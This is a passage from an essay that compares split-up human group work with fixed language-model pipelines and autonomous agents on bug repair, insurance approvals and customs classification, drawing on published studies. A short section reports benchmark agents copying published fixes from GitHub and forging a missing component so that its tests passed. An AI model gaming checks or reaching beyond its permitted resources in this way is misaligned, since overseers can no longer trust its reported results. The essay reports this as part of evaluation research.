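When an office in Punjab restricted a buyer's freedom, it also lost the use of her knowledge. Researchers who study group work have tried to restrict people more selectively, by splitting complex jobs among capable workers so that each does only a small part. The workers are as intelligent as before, but they lose *continuity* if they have to hand over a job before it is finished, *context* if they can't see the rest of it, and the *freedom to replan* if they can't change its steps.

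If open-ended work needs goal-directed components, splitting it up should do the most harm when people lose the freedom to replan. If competence is enough, giving people good notes and a view of the whole job should repair most of the damage.

### Ten minutes on a stranger's program

Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts from a thought experiment in which you have fifteen minutes to answer a hard question but can delegate parts of it to a hundred assistants, who are as capable and motivated as you are and also have fifteen minutes each. If each assistant has a hundred assistants too, you have 10,100 helpers. Together they have about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, but none of them has enough time to learn an unfamiliar field of physics.

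Ought, a research organisation that wanted to use machine learning to support careful reasoning, tried to find out which difficult problems can be solved by combining small contributions from people who mostly don't know the big picture. It called this approach *factored cognition*. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had proposed training AI systems on similarly small pieces of reasoning, and his proposal depends on being able to split hard thinking into such pieces.

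A group can always match its best member by letting her do everything, so Ought had to limit how much each person did. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people worked mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each participant usually had 90 seconds to answer a question or break it into smaller ones for other people, who saw little beyond what she sent them. Participants lacked continuity and most of the context, but they could divide their questions however they liked.

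Ought reported that questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. It also came to think that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and that limiting how much text they could read and write would be better.

Ought had expected a human manager to decide who should work on which question, but the manager found this harder than Ought had foreseen. At least this part of coordinating the work turned out to be rote, since a program took it over using fixed rules, such as finishing the smaller questions before returning to the one they came from.

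In another experiment, the relay, volunteers took turns on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually call for a short program. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the code and some notes to the next. Players could read the whole problem and change anything their predecessors had done, so their main handicap was the loss of continuity. In all, 103 volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. On one problem, a chain of 41 people failed because of a bug in a single line.

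The volunteers solved only four of the 40 problems, but they spread their time thinly. An interim report from Ought, written after 281 turns, shows that 15 of the problems had received fewer than five turns, or at most 40 minutes each. Nobody knows how many problems the same people would have solved alone, because Ought only estimated the solo times. Some volunteers couldn't have solved the problems however long they had, so it is hard to blame the failures on the handovers.

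Players also needed several attempts to learn the game. A group does better if each player makes a small contribution and leaves the next one in a better position, but most people's instinct is to get as far as possible in ten minutes. It seemed to help when players restated the problem in simpler terms, wrote tests for the parts of the program, and kept a list of next steps. In doing so, they wrote down some of what a programmer working alone would simply remember.

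A lone programmer makes one-line mistakes too, but she may remember which lines she wrote in a hurry. Someone who inherits the work of forty strangers has to trust it or check it, and can't check much in ten minutes. All 41 people in the long chain were pursuing the goal, so a lack of such people doesn't explain why it failed.

### Programming in small pieces

In *microtask programming*, a developer gets a piece of work that takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of the rest of the program. Aghayi and LaToza tested this in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, giving 28 developers 205 minutes to write part of the software for an online shop. Fourteen worked alone with their usual tools, each on a separate copy. The others worked in two crowds of seven.

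The crowds' software assigned tasks at random. A developer saw one function (a named block of code that does a particular job), a description of what it should do, and any code others had already written for it. She had 15 minutes to pick a missing behaviour, write a test for it and make the function pass. In other tasks, a developer reviewed someone else's contribution and accepted or rejected it.

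Crowd members therefore lost context, because they could see only one function at a time. They also lost much of their continuity, because the next task might concern a different function. They couldn't change how the shop was divided, although they chose what to add next within a function.

A hidden set of tests covered 39 behaviours. The solo developers got 5.28 of them right on average, and the crowds got 29.5. Aghayi and LaToza report this as a 5.76-fold gain in speed, though their averages work out at 5.6. Crowd members were less productive individually, at 1.2 correct behaviours an hour compared with 1.6 for solo developers. Seven solo developers with entirely separate jobs would have produced about 37 correct behaviours between them, so splitting the work this finely reduced output by roughly a fifth.

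Part of the loss came from rework. Only 54 per cent of the code that crowd members submitted remained at the end, and others had rewritten or deleted the rest. Crowd members also spent about 40 per cent of their time away from their tasks, for example reading messages, answering questions and taking breaks.

Four reviewers, who didn't know how each program had been produced, rated the quality of the crowds' code 3.7 out of 5 and the solo code 3.3. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only two crowds, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

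The short session probably favored the crowds. Solo developers had to learn their way around about 2,000 lines of existing code and took 164 minutes on average to finish their first job, which left them roughly an hour. Crowd members took only 44 minutes, partly because their first job was about seven lines of code rather than 51. In a project lasting months, the solo developers would have had much longer to use what they had learned. The study also didn't include a conventional team of seven, so the 5.76 figure compares seven people with one.

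A bigger omission is the time spent dividing up the shop, which the experimenters didn't measure. They split it into nine parts and described each one in detail before the session began. Aghayi and LaToza describe an industrial project that gives some idea of the effort, studied in *Can Microtask Programming Work in Industry?* (Saito, Iimura and colleagues, 2020). A designer and an engineer spent two weeks analysing the requirements and preparing the design, and six workers then built a web application from it in four weeks. Preparation took a seventh of the labour if all six worked full time, and a larger share if they didn't.

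The same team examined two more company projects in *How many pomodoros do professional engineers need to complete a microtask* (Saito, Iimura and colleagues, 2024). Full-time staff designed each system, wrote the small specifications and answered questions about them. Microtask workers could not talk to one another. They wrote 56 per cent of the code in one project and 71 per cent in the other. The full-time staff wrote the rest and handled the tasks that required knowledge of the system's architecture or database. Saito and colleagues state that microtasks can't produce all the code of a system.

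These companies organised programming much as de Prony organised the calculation of logarithms, except that the people at the bottom were professional engineers whose small tasks still needed thought. Evidently, skilled people can do useful work without seeing the product they are working on, as long as someone else has seen it first.

### When the plan turns out to be wrong

The online shop's design worked for a few hours. Longer projects tend to need changes to their original plan, so it matters who is allowed to make them.

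The usual way to organise a paid online crowd is a workflow. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues at Stanford University extended workflows from simple tasks to the work of skilled freelancers. They linked the experts' tasks in a sequence, with each person handing results to the next. Designers have since applied crowd workflow techniques to chains of language-model calls, as *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) describes.

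The group later examined what happens when such a sequence doesn't suit the job. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) followed 22 workers in six web-development teams. The main thing they lacked was the freedom to replan. According to 1cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting*, a set of student notes on the study, workers sometimes saw a better option but the workflow kept them from taking it. 1cademy also reports that if someone early in the sequence dropped out, everyone after them had to wait for a replacement.

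Some of these teams evidently had the necessary intelligence and information, because someone had noticed that the plan was wrong. But they had too little context. Each worker could complete a step alone, which encouraged people to think about that step rather than the finished website. Workers on different steps communicated little, so an early design choice could cause trouble later.

1cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* lists the remedies the researchers proposed for both problems. Telling workers how their choices affect people later in the process would give them context. A panic button would let them report a bad plan, and a hired project manager would respond. The button wouldn't have helped much without a manager, since some workers already knew what was wrong.

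Much the same group had already tried letting a crowd change the plan. In *Flash Organizations*, Valentine, Retelny and colleagues (2017) report that teams with fixed workflows kept failing at complex, open-ended goals in their pilots. They then built a platform on which freelancers could edit the organisation, including its tasks, roles and reporting lines. A worker would copy the current plan, change the copy and send it to the person one level up, who could accept or reject it. If the new plan needed another designer, the platform could usually find one in about 14 minutes.

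Valentine and colleagues recruited outsiders to lead three projects, each with a budget and a six-week deadline. One produced an app that let ambulance crews warn a hospital about incoming patients, another a storytelling card game, and the third a company website for planning workshops with clients. Together the projects used 93 freelancers, who completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours, and cost about $89,000. All three met their goals, and expert reviewers rated the products at least average in quality.

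The project teams changed their plans 566 times. When the ambulance team showed its prototype to local users, the leader learned that it didn't suit severe cases. He sketched new screens, and his team leads added 15 tasks. He also began to wonder about American medical privacy law. The freelance platform had no specialists in that law, so he hired a web security engineer in Egypt to learn it. Probably no one could have put these steps into a workflow at the start.

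Team leads proposed 68 per cent of the changes. Based on the figures for each project, project leaders proposed about 22 per cent and ordinary workers about 9 per cent, though the paper's running text reverses these two. So most of the replanning came from people in the middle, who knew both what the leader wanted and what the programmers were struggling with.

Valentine and colleagues aimed only to show that a crowd could do this kind of work, and they had no comparison group. Their organisations also differed from the failed pilots in several ways at once, since they had a hierarchy and could hire people as the work progressed. Some workers thought the freedom to adapt had led to less careful planning.

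### Did the workers lack a goal, or only memory and context?

The relay is good evidence about memory, since each player started almost from scratch and better notes seemed to help. But every player knew the group's goal and could replan at any time, so it is poor evidence about goals. The microtask experiment also fits the view that context and memory matter most. Developers who had lost both were only somewhat less productive, because the task descriptions contained nearly everything they needed.

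The blocked web-development teams are harder to explain this way, because better notes would not have let a worker adopt the better option. Someone needed the power to replace a step, which favours the necessity explanation.

But this doesn't show that the worker who spots the problem must be goal-directed. A non-agentic problem-solver could answer "Will this step still work, and if not, what would?" and leave the decision to someone else. Some of the blocked workers had, in effect, found the answer, but nobody in the workflow had the job of asking for it or acting on it. One person with that job might have been enough for a whole team.

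Workers also did badly when they had freedom without context. Turkomatic, an earlier system, let an online crowd plan its own division of labour. A worker either solved a task or broke it into smaller ones for other people. According to 1cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, unsupervised workers struggled with the planning and had only a limited understanding of what the *requester*, the person paying for the work, wanted. Tasks succeeded when the requester stepped in to give feedback and edit the plan, according to 1cademy's notes on the discussion. De Prony's adders were also removed from the purpose of their job, but they didn't have to make decisions that depended on it.

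In *Mechanical Novel* (2016), a story-writing experiment, crowds reflected on a draft, chose a high-level goal for improving it and turned that goal into specific revisions. They wrote better stories than crowds in a traditional workflow. This is probably the most direct comparison in favour of letting workers choose goals. But these workers probably also had more context, because finding a problem with the storytelling requires considering how the parts of the story fit together. A fairer test would show both crowds the whole story and let only one choose what to fix.

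The participants in all of these experiments still had goals. Even a developer with one function and 15 minutes wants to finish it, and several of them wanted to climb the leaderboard that ranked the crowd. The experiments therefore can't show that a system made entirely of parts without goals would work. But the microtask crowds built three-quarters of the shop's behaviours while looking at one function at a time, which suggests that not every part has to pursue the goal of the whole. This supports Drexler's claim that an open agency can keep the overall goal, the planning and the execution separate.

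The difficulty of splitting work also depends on who does it. People need time to read each other's notes and more time to trust them, and they forget a good deal between tasks. A worker who could reread the entire project in seconds before each step would avoid much of this difficulty, whether or not they had goals.

### Why somebody still divides the work

Each of these successes depended on someone who designed the pieces or could revise them. Experimenters did this in the microtask experiment, full-time staff in the companies, the requester in Turkomatic, and project leaders and team leads in the flash organisations. The writers in *Mechanical Novel* chose their own revisions, but within a cycle of reflection and revision that researchers had designed.

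When work is split up, the pieces still have to fit together. Suppose one developer writes the function that adds up a shopping basket and another writes the one that charges the customer's card. If the basket function gives its total in dollars and the card function expects cents, both can pass their own tests while the shop charges 40 cents for a 40-dollar coat. Neither developer can see the mistake by looking only at her own function. Somebody has to choose the unit before they start, or look at both functions afterwards.

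A plan can also be carried out perfectly and still be the wrong plan. Each screen of the ambulance app might have worked as specified, and the app would still have been useless for the most badly injured patients. Only someone who compared the product with what a hospital needs could discover this. Splitting work into small tasks makes this comparison rarer, because people who see only one piece can't judge the whole product.

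A question-answering system without goals might do much of the designer's work. A competent one could give a good answer to "How should I divide an online shop into functions?" It could also check whether the basket and card functions use the same unit, if somebody thought to ask. But over several weeks, someone has to keep noticing what to ask.

The ambulance project suggests that that person may need little technical knowledge. Valentine and Bernstein's *Leading the Future of Work* describes the project's leader as an emergency-room doctor with no background in engineering or product design. He asked an Android developer to draw up the plan and let her run much of the project. Team leads proposed 93 per cent of the changes, and he proposed the rest. He contributed the idea, an understanding of what the hospital needed, and the decision to redesign the app after users had tried it.

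He could set the goal while others did nearly all the engineering. But besides answering his questions, his team leads noticed problems, proposed new tasks and recruited people without waiting for him to ask. If they had only answered questions, he would have had to know what to ask about a kind of work he had never done.

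## Software repair by fixed pipelines and by AI agents

Unlike crowd workers, who bring goals to even the smallest task, a language model doesn't have to be goal-directed. The same model can run in a fixed workflow or as an AI agent. Researchers have compared the two approaches on repairing software bugs, where tests can make it easy to check whether a repair works.

Most of these comparisons use SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from the code-sharing website GitHub. A system gets a bug report and the program's code, and must write a *patch*, a set of changes to that code. It succeeds if the patched program passes hidden tests that came with the developers' own fix. SWE-bench Lite has 300 of these problems, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 that people have checked and found solvable.

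### Agentless, stage by stage

Most software repair systems in 2024 were agents. To test whether they needed to be, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) built *Agentless*, a pipeline in which the model never chooses the next step.

Agentless first has to find the fault in a program that may have hundreds of files. It shows the model the bug report and a list of the file names and asks which files look suspicious. A separate search looks for code that resembles the text of the report, and the pipeline keeps the three files that rank highest across both methods. It then shows the model an outline of those files, with the names of the functions but not the code inside them, and asks which parts matter. Finally, it shows the code of those parts and asks which lines to edit. It asks this last question four times, with some randomness in the answers, to get four sets of locations.

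The model writes ten patches for each set, 40 in total. It also writes 40 small tests meant to reproduce the bug. Agentless runs these tests on the unrepaired program, throws out those that don't show the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest.

To choose a patch, the pipeline runs the program's existing tests and keeps the patches that break the fewest. If any of these pass the new test, it keeps only those. It then submits the most common patch, ignoring differences in spacing and comments. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) sorts repair systems by who decides the order of the work, and puts Agentless in a group with no agent.

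With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of that year, Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, or 32 per cent, at an average cost of $0.70 a problem. The best open-source agent, AutoCodeRover-v2, fixed 92, and a difference of four could easily be luck. SWE-agent, one of the best-known open-source agents, fixed 55 with the same model and cost $2.53 a problem. Several commercial agents with secret designs did better than Agentless, and the best fixed 43 per cent. Even so, OpenAI adopted Agentless to demonstrate what GPT-4o and the later o1 could do.

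Agentless failed on many problems when locating the fault. It identified the right file in 82 per cent of cases, but its four sets of locations together covered the lines the developers had changed in only 56 per cent. If it searched the wrong place, it could not detect the error and go back.

### One attempt or forty

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, later trained a model called Kimi-Dev for this kind of pipeline. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Kimi-Dev* that the model solved 60.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified as a fixed workflow, and 48.6 per cent after they adapted it to act as an agent. But the workflow wrote 40 patches and 40 tests for every problem before choosing a patch, while the agent had one attempt. With one patch and one test, the workflow solved 48.0 per cent, about the same as the agent, so its other 12 points came from writing more patches and tests and choosing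 among the patches.

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of how coding agents are built, warns that a system that writes 40 mediocre patches and picks the best may outscore one that carefully improves a single good patch. Even "one attempt" can mean different amounts of work, since Kimi-Dev's agent could take up to 100 turns in its attempt, running code and revising as it went.

More attempts helped the agent too. At least one of its ten attempts was right on 74.0 per cent of the problems, while the workflow needed 30 attempts to reach 73.8 per cent. Both figures assume that the right patch can always be identified among the attempts, but Yang and colleagues take them as a sign that agents have higher potential.

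More surprisingly, teaching Kimi-Dev the stages separately greatly reduced the data needed to turn it into an agent. The Kimi-Dev team first trained the model to find the right files, edit code and write tests. It learned editing by trial and error, with a reward only when the result worked. The team then trained it on 5,016 records of another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working as an agent. Without the stage training, the original model needed about 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of agent records to reach its best score on a first attempt. The stage-trained model matched that score with about 8 million.

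Yang and colleagues also counted how often each agent would have succeeded if it had stopped after its first fix. Over three runs, the stage-trained agent would have had 605 successes, and continuing past the first fix added 113. The original model would have had 484, and continuing added 94. So most of the gain from stage training came from better first fixes, and about a sixth of each agent's final successes depended on further testing and revision. This fits Barak's suggestion that a model can acquire most of its competence without acting, and need only a little extra training to become an agent.

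### Comparisons with the same model

Kimi-Dev's agent had extra training that its workflow version lacked, so the comparison doesn't quite hold the model fixed. Older results come closer. In *PatchPilot*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) kept the stages in a fixed order but let the pipeline return to earlier ones. If no patch passes all the tests, PatchPilot gives the model the best patch and its test results to improve on. If a whole batch passes no new tests, it searches for the fault again. This loop raised the number of fixes on SWE-bench Lite from 125 to 136.

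PatchPilot also cost only $0.99 a problem on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while OpenHands, an open-source agent, cost $2.19 and did no better. Li and colleagues then ran both systems three times with GPT-4o on 45 problems that both had solved before. PatchPilot solved 30, 32 and 35 of them, and OpenHands solved 15, 20 and 21. Li and colleagues still thought agents might be capable of more, because an agent can fit its procedure to the bug. They chose a fixed workflow because it cost less and gave steadier results.

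In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) collected many such results, but they caution that the model versions, settings and numbers of retries often differed. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* adds a cleaner comparison, using a larger Moonshot model that was not retrained between tests. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems each system solved.

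| Model | Fixed workflow | Agent | Patches the workflow could choose from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.8 (Agentless) | 23.2 (SWE-agent) | 40 | Guo and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8 (Agentless), 53.6 (PatchPilot) | 49.0 (SWE-agent with added tools), 53.0 (OpenHands) | Several | Guo and colleagues |
| Kimi-Dev | 48.0 | 48.6 | 1 | Yang and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8 | 65.8 | 1 | *Kimi K2 Technical Report* |

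Kimi K2 scored 14 points higher when it could choose its own steps. The gap is similar for Claude Sonnet 4, which solved 50.2 per cent of tasks in the same one-patch workflow, while Guo and colleagues list scores of 65 to 72 per cent for agents built on it.

This is close to the test that would best separate the two explanations, and it favours necessity. But the K2 workflow wrote a single patch and ran no tests, while the agent could run anything. Part of the gap therefore comes from feedback, which a fixed pipeline can also use. If testing and selecting among 40 patches had added 12 points, as it did for Kimi-Dev, the K2 workflow would have reached about 64 per cent, nearly level with the agent's single attempt. However, the agent also gained from selection, reaching 71.6 per cent with several attempts. My guess is that a good pipeline closes much of the gap but not all of it, though applying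 one model's gain to another is risky.

Letting a model choose its own steps can worsen its performance on small, well-defined jobs. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports a test of models on writing single functions. A model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 67 when it wrote the function directly, 40 as an agent with ten steps, and 64 as an agent with 75 steps. A much smaller model did better as an agent, but it scored badly either way.

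### Where the benchmarks stand in late 2026

All these scores are now out of date. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest systems have saturated SWE-bench Verified. In October, the same team published a corrected version of a harder successor, with 642 tasks, many of which require changes to several files. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 per cent of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2 per cent. On the 51 hardest tasks, scores ranged from 52.9 to 98.0 per cent.

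All 11 systems are agents. Dan and colleagues didn't test a fixed pipeline, so their results don't show that one would fail with the same models.

The researchers ran three models in three agent programs each. The choice of program explained only 0.3 per cent of the variation in success, while the choice of task explained 32 per cent. One of these programs, mini-swe-agent, gives the model a command line and little else. Designers who let a strong model choose its own steps apparently don't need to give it much more than a command line.

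Security bugs are harder to fix. The best agent in *PatchBench* (2026) blocked the original attack in 97 per cent of cases, but solved only 59 per cent of tasks once the benchmark also checked for related attacks and damage to the program's normal behaviour.

Agents also chose some steps that nobody wanted. Before Dan and colleagues cut off internet access, one leading model copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Only 237 of those successes remained after they blocked the site. Other agents couldn't download a component they needed, so they forged one, and the forgeries passed the tests until Dan and colleagues began grading each patch on a clean machine. The model in a pipeline like Agentless only answers questions, so it has no internet connection or computer to tamper with.

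### An optimizer made of single answers

In Agentless, each call to the model answers a question about files, lines or tests and then ends, so no single call pursues the goal of a repaired program. The pipeline as a whole is still an optimizer, because it searches among 40 patches for one that scores well. Ordinary code outside the model compares the patches and chooses one.

Kimi-Dev's workflow uses an explicit formula. Each patch gets

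score = (share of failing checks it repairs) + (share of passing checks it leaves intact).

Suppose the model's tests contain 10 checks that the faulty program fails and 50 that it passes. Patch A makes 8 of the 10 pass and keeps 45 of the 50 passing, so it scores 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. Patch B makes all 10 pass but keeps only 30 of the 50 passing, so it scores 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6, and the workflow submits Patch A.

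Selection of this kind can help fix many more problems. When Agentless chose patches only by how often they occurred, it fixed 77 problems. Using the existing tests raised this to 81, and using the new tests raised it to 96. A perfect selector would have fixed 126, the number of problems with at least one correct patch among the 40. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gain for a small model that NVIDIA's researchers had trained on the Agentless stages. Extra sampling and selection raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 43.1 to 53.8 per cent.

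If a model fixed a particular bug in 5 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one correct patch in 40 would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 per cent. Real attempts are far from independent, because a model that misreads a bug report once will probably misread it again. A selector also cannot find a correct patch if the model never wrote one.

The selector is also only as reliable as its tests. Agentless found tests that seemed to reproduce the bug for 213 of the 300 problems, but the tests accepted the developers' own fix for only 94 of those problems. In the other cases, the pipeline was selecting for something other than a correct repair. Selection can therefore push a system towards a bad outcome even if every model call is harmless, and inspecting the calls one by one would not reveal this. Programs that search for mathematical constructions repeat such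 selection over many rounds.

An optimizer of this kind still falls short of a goal-directed component. If all 40 patches are bad, Agentless submits one of them anyway. PatchPilot comes closer because it tries again when its patches fail, but it follows if-then rules that its designers wrote. An agent can respond to a result that no rule covers, for example by concluding that the fault is in a different component from the one named in the bug report.

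### Why the pipeline did so well in 2024

Weak agents are part of the answer. Xia and colleagues noted that an agent could take 30 or 40 turns on a bug, and that one wrong step could spoil all the later ones. Suppose each step has a 3 per cent chance of an unrecoverable mistake. A five-stage pipeline then avoids such mistakes 86 per cent of the time, but an agent that takes 30 steps avoids them only 40 per cent of the time. If a better model cuts the chance to 0.5 per cent, the pipeline's figure rises to 98 per cent and the agent's to 86. The agent gains far more from the improvement, and this calculation leaves out its ability to catch its own errors. That ability seems to matter, because in Dan and colleagues' runs, testing after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of success.

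The bugs were also unusually well described. In SWE-bench Lite, 4 per cent of the reports contained the exact patch, another 10 per cent gave every step of the solution, and about half identified the file to fix. Agentless stayed in ninth place after Xia and colleagues removed the reports that contained the patch, misled the reader or left out essential information, so giveaways don't explain its ranking. But when a report gave no clue to the fault's location, the commercial agents did better than Agentless, which Xia and colleagues attribute to the agents' search tools. Guo and colleagues conclude that fixed pipelines can beat agents when the aim is narrow and a machine can check the result.

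SWE-Bench Pro doesn't remove this advantage, because its tasks come with written requirements. A customer who complains that the website "feels wrong" doesn't provide any.

The designers' knowledge probably mattered at least as much. Nobody can write the fix for an unknown bug in advance, but programmers have long known to find the fault, change the code and test the result. Agentless builds in that knowledge, including details such as showing the model an outline before the full code, which was cheaper and found the right place more often. PatchPilot's designers improved the stages for finding faults and writing patches, which let it fix 116 problems instead of 98 with the same model, before they added any tests. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five repair systems that all used GPT-4o. The best solved 147 problems in SWE-bench Lite, and the five solved 184 different problems between them. Some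 of that difference comes from having five tries, but it also suggests that no single procedure suited every bug.

So people still did the planning, as they had in de Prony's workshop, but they did it once for all 300 problems. Firms save effort the same way when they set up workflows for their own paperwork. The steps have become larger since de Prony. His adders needed instructions for every sum, whereas the designers of a pipeline can tell a language model to "find the faulty lines" and leave the rest to it. A more competent component lets designers write down more kinds of work in advance, as one would expect from the availability explanation.

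Agents also get some of this knowledge from people. Yang and colleagues report that SWE-agent's standard instructions list five stages: explore the program, reproduce the error, edit the code, run the test again and check unusual cases. The agent may skip a stage or return to an earlier one. Agentless must follow its stages in order, even when the first test result shows that it looked in the wrong file.

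## How offices use language models in 2025 and 2026

Many offices now give language models work such as handling insurance requests and replying to angry customers, though few can check the results as quickly as a programmer can test a repaired program. The people who build these systems face the same choice between fixed workflows and agents, and so far they have mostly let the models decide very little.

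### What the builders chose

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed the teams behind 20 systems in use or on trial between April and November 2025, and analysed survey answers about 86 such systems, many of them in finance, technology and corporate services. Although they call all of these systems agents, 16 of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, which makes their systems workflows, at least at the top level. Only one team let its system explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

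In the survey, 68 per cent of systems ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47 per cent ran for fewer than five. Research prototypes ran for many more steps.

One of the workflows helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for a treatment. It looks up what the patient's policy covers, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The model decides how to do each task, but it can't change the order of the tasks. A second model rates how confident it is in each answer. Human experts check the doubtful answers and a random sample of the rest. Without these checks, the team may learn of a mistake only when somebody loses money or a patient's approval comes late.

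Judging medical necessity takes more general competence than the programs that handled Dutch student grants and traffic fines had. In the insurance workflow, a language model supplies that competence within a step, while the designers set the order of the steps. The workflow still has some goal-directed parts, because a model that decides how to complete a review is pursuing a small goal, as were the programmers who were given one function and 15 minutes.

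The builders told Pan and colleagues that they fixed the sequence of steps to keep control and let experts catch errors. They limited the number of steps because some problems were too complex, models plan differently from one run to the next, and long runs are slow. Of those surveyed, 38 per cent named core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority in development, while 17 per cent named compliance and 3 per cent governance. Many teams also restricted what a model could access or change. One system investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers but can't change the software. A newer model didn't always help, because it could break a workflow that a team had tuned to the old one.

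These percentages are rough. Pan and colleagues found the interviewed teams through their own contacts, starting with large technology companies, and advertised the survey at events for people who build agents. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and only 60 people answered the question about steps. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They also studied only systems that had reached at least a trial, so they can't tell how many freer agents firms had tried and abandoned.

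### Workflows against agent loops

The builders may simply have been cautious. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested whether workflows do better. Over about six weeks, they wrote one for each of 19 tasks, from tax calculations to work with medical records. They then gave the same model and tools to an agent that chose its own steps. On average, the workflows got 64 per cent right and cost $0.70 per 100 cases, while the agent got 56 per cent right and cost $1.66. They add that good workflows are often faster too.

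The workflows outscored the agent on 12 of the 19 tasks. They scored 50 per cent to the agent's 15 on tax calculations, and 75 to its 32 on questions about financial data. The agent won by smaller margins. In serving retail customers, for example, it scored 56 per cent and the workflow 52. The next step is probably hardest to foresee in that task, because it depends on what the customer says.

The model in these runs was DeepSeek-V3.1, which is now old, and the agent's tool calls often failed because of simple errors that a better model would make less often. It is harder to blame a weak agent for another result, which is that a single call to the model, with no tools but with carefully written instructions, also averaged 56 per cent. Much of the advantage over a plainer prompt came from instructions that suggested a procedure, and knowing the procedure seems to have helped about as much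 as being free to invent one.

In the main comparison, a person still had to know the procedure, but Kumar and colleagues went on to automate this part as well. A stronger model read the cases that a workflow had got wrong and rewrote the workflow. A fixed rule kept the new version only if it scored better on test cases, and the cycle then repeated. On eight of the tasks, workflows written by people averaged 55 per cent, while the best automatic method, using tools that a model had also written, reached 76 per cent. This resembles de Prony's workshop, except that a machine did some of the planning. People still chose the tasks and supplied the correct answers.

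On three of the eight tasks, the stronger model replaced language models entirely with ordinary programs, sometimes hundreds of steps long, that extracted the facts from the question and searched for a solution. This raised accuracy on a trip-planning task from 21 to 100 per cent. Nobody had noticed beforehand that the work was rote, so an agent's success on a test of "planning" is weak evidence that the test needed an agent.

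### Finding the customs code for a phone screen film

Every product that crosses a border needs a code from the Harmonized System, an international list of about 5,000 groups of goods. The code determines the import duty. Customs authorities process more than a billion declarations a year. The list is public, but resolving conflicts between its rules takes training.

In *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that some of them built at China's customs administration with university and company researchers. The system goes through six stages in a fixed order. One example is a listing for "50 pcs HD hydrogel film for all phones" that also includes words like "matte" and "anti-blue-ray".

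1. The model extracts the facts that matter: a thin, self-adhesive film made of a plastic called TPU, for protecting phone screens. It sets the marketing terms aside.
2. A search program finds about forty possible headings, including several for plastics and one for phone parts.
3. The model reads the titles of these headings and keeps about ten.
4. It then reads the legal notes that apply to those ten and keeps three. The notes can rule out a heading that looked strong. Heading 39.19 covers self-adhesive plastic film, and 39.26 covers "other articles of plastics". A specific heading takes priority over a catch-all, so 39.19 wins.
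5. The model chooses a six-digit code within the heading, here 3919.90.
6. It ranks its best three codes and quotes the rules for and against each.

The model never decides what to do next. The designers could fix the order of the steps because the tariff is organised into chapters, headings and subheadings. They have to prepare the affected parts of the system again whenever China revises the tariff, usually once a year.

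Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 632 products from a benchmark rather than on live declarations, and it got the first six digits right for 64.2 per cent. The benchmark comes from *HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025), where the best agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 62.4 per cent at six digits. GPT-5 without tools scored about 60 per cent. The results show that a fixed sequence can perform about as well as an agent on this task. They don't show which design is better, because the differences are small and the workflow used a different model.

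The agent scored 46.8 per cent on the full ten-digit code, where the last four digits depend on the country. GPT-5 alone scored 29.3 and human experts scored 95. When Yang and colleagues gave the agent the experts' written decision rules, its score fell to 43.8. The drop could be chance, but the rules evidently didn't bring the agent close to the experts' score. The Chinese workflow loads each rule at the stage where it applies, which may be a better use of the same knowledge.

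The screen film counted as one of the workflow's mistakes, because the benchmark gives the answer as 3926.90. Zhang and colleagues had a language model and then a trained classifier review all 226 disagreements of this sort. The reviewers sided with the workflow in 96 cases and with the benchmark in 34. They thought professionals could reasonably differ in 83 cases, and found faulty data in the other 13. If the 96 and the 13 no longer count as mistakes, accuracy rises to

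(406 + 96 + 13) ÷ 632 = 81.5 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues give 85.8 per cent, which doesn't follow from their own counts. Both figures probably overstate the system's performance, because nobody reviewed the 406 answers that matched the benchmark, and some of those may also be wrong.

The 158 errors at the level of the four-digit heading give some idea of what letting the model choose its own steps would add. In 35 of them, the search never found the right heading and no later stage could search again, whereas an agent could have. In 102 others, the right heading was on the model's final list, but the model chose a different one. Letting it choose its own steps would have helped with these errors of judgement only if it had detected its own uncertainty.

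Designers can list the stages of classifying goods, but nobody has managed to write down every judgement those stages require. Until recently, a customs office needed a person to make those judgements.

### Whether offices allow more autonomy than before

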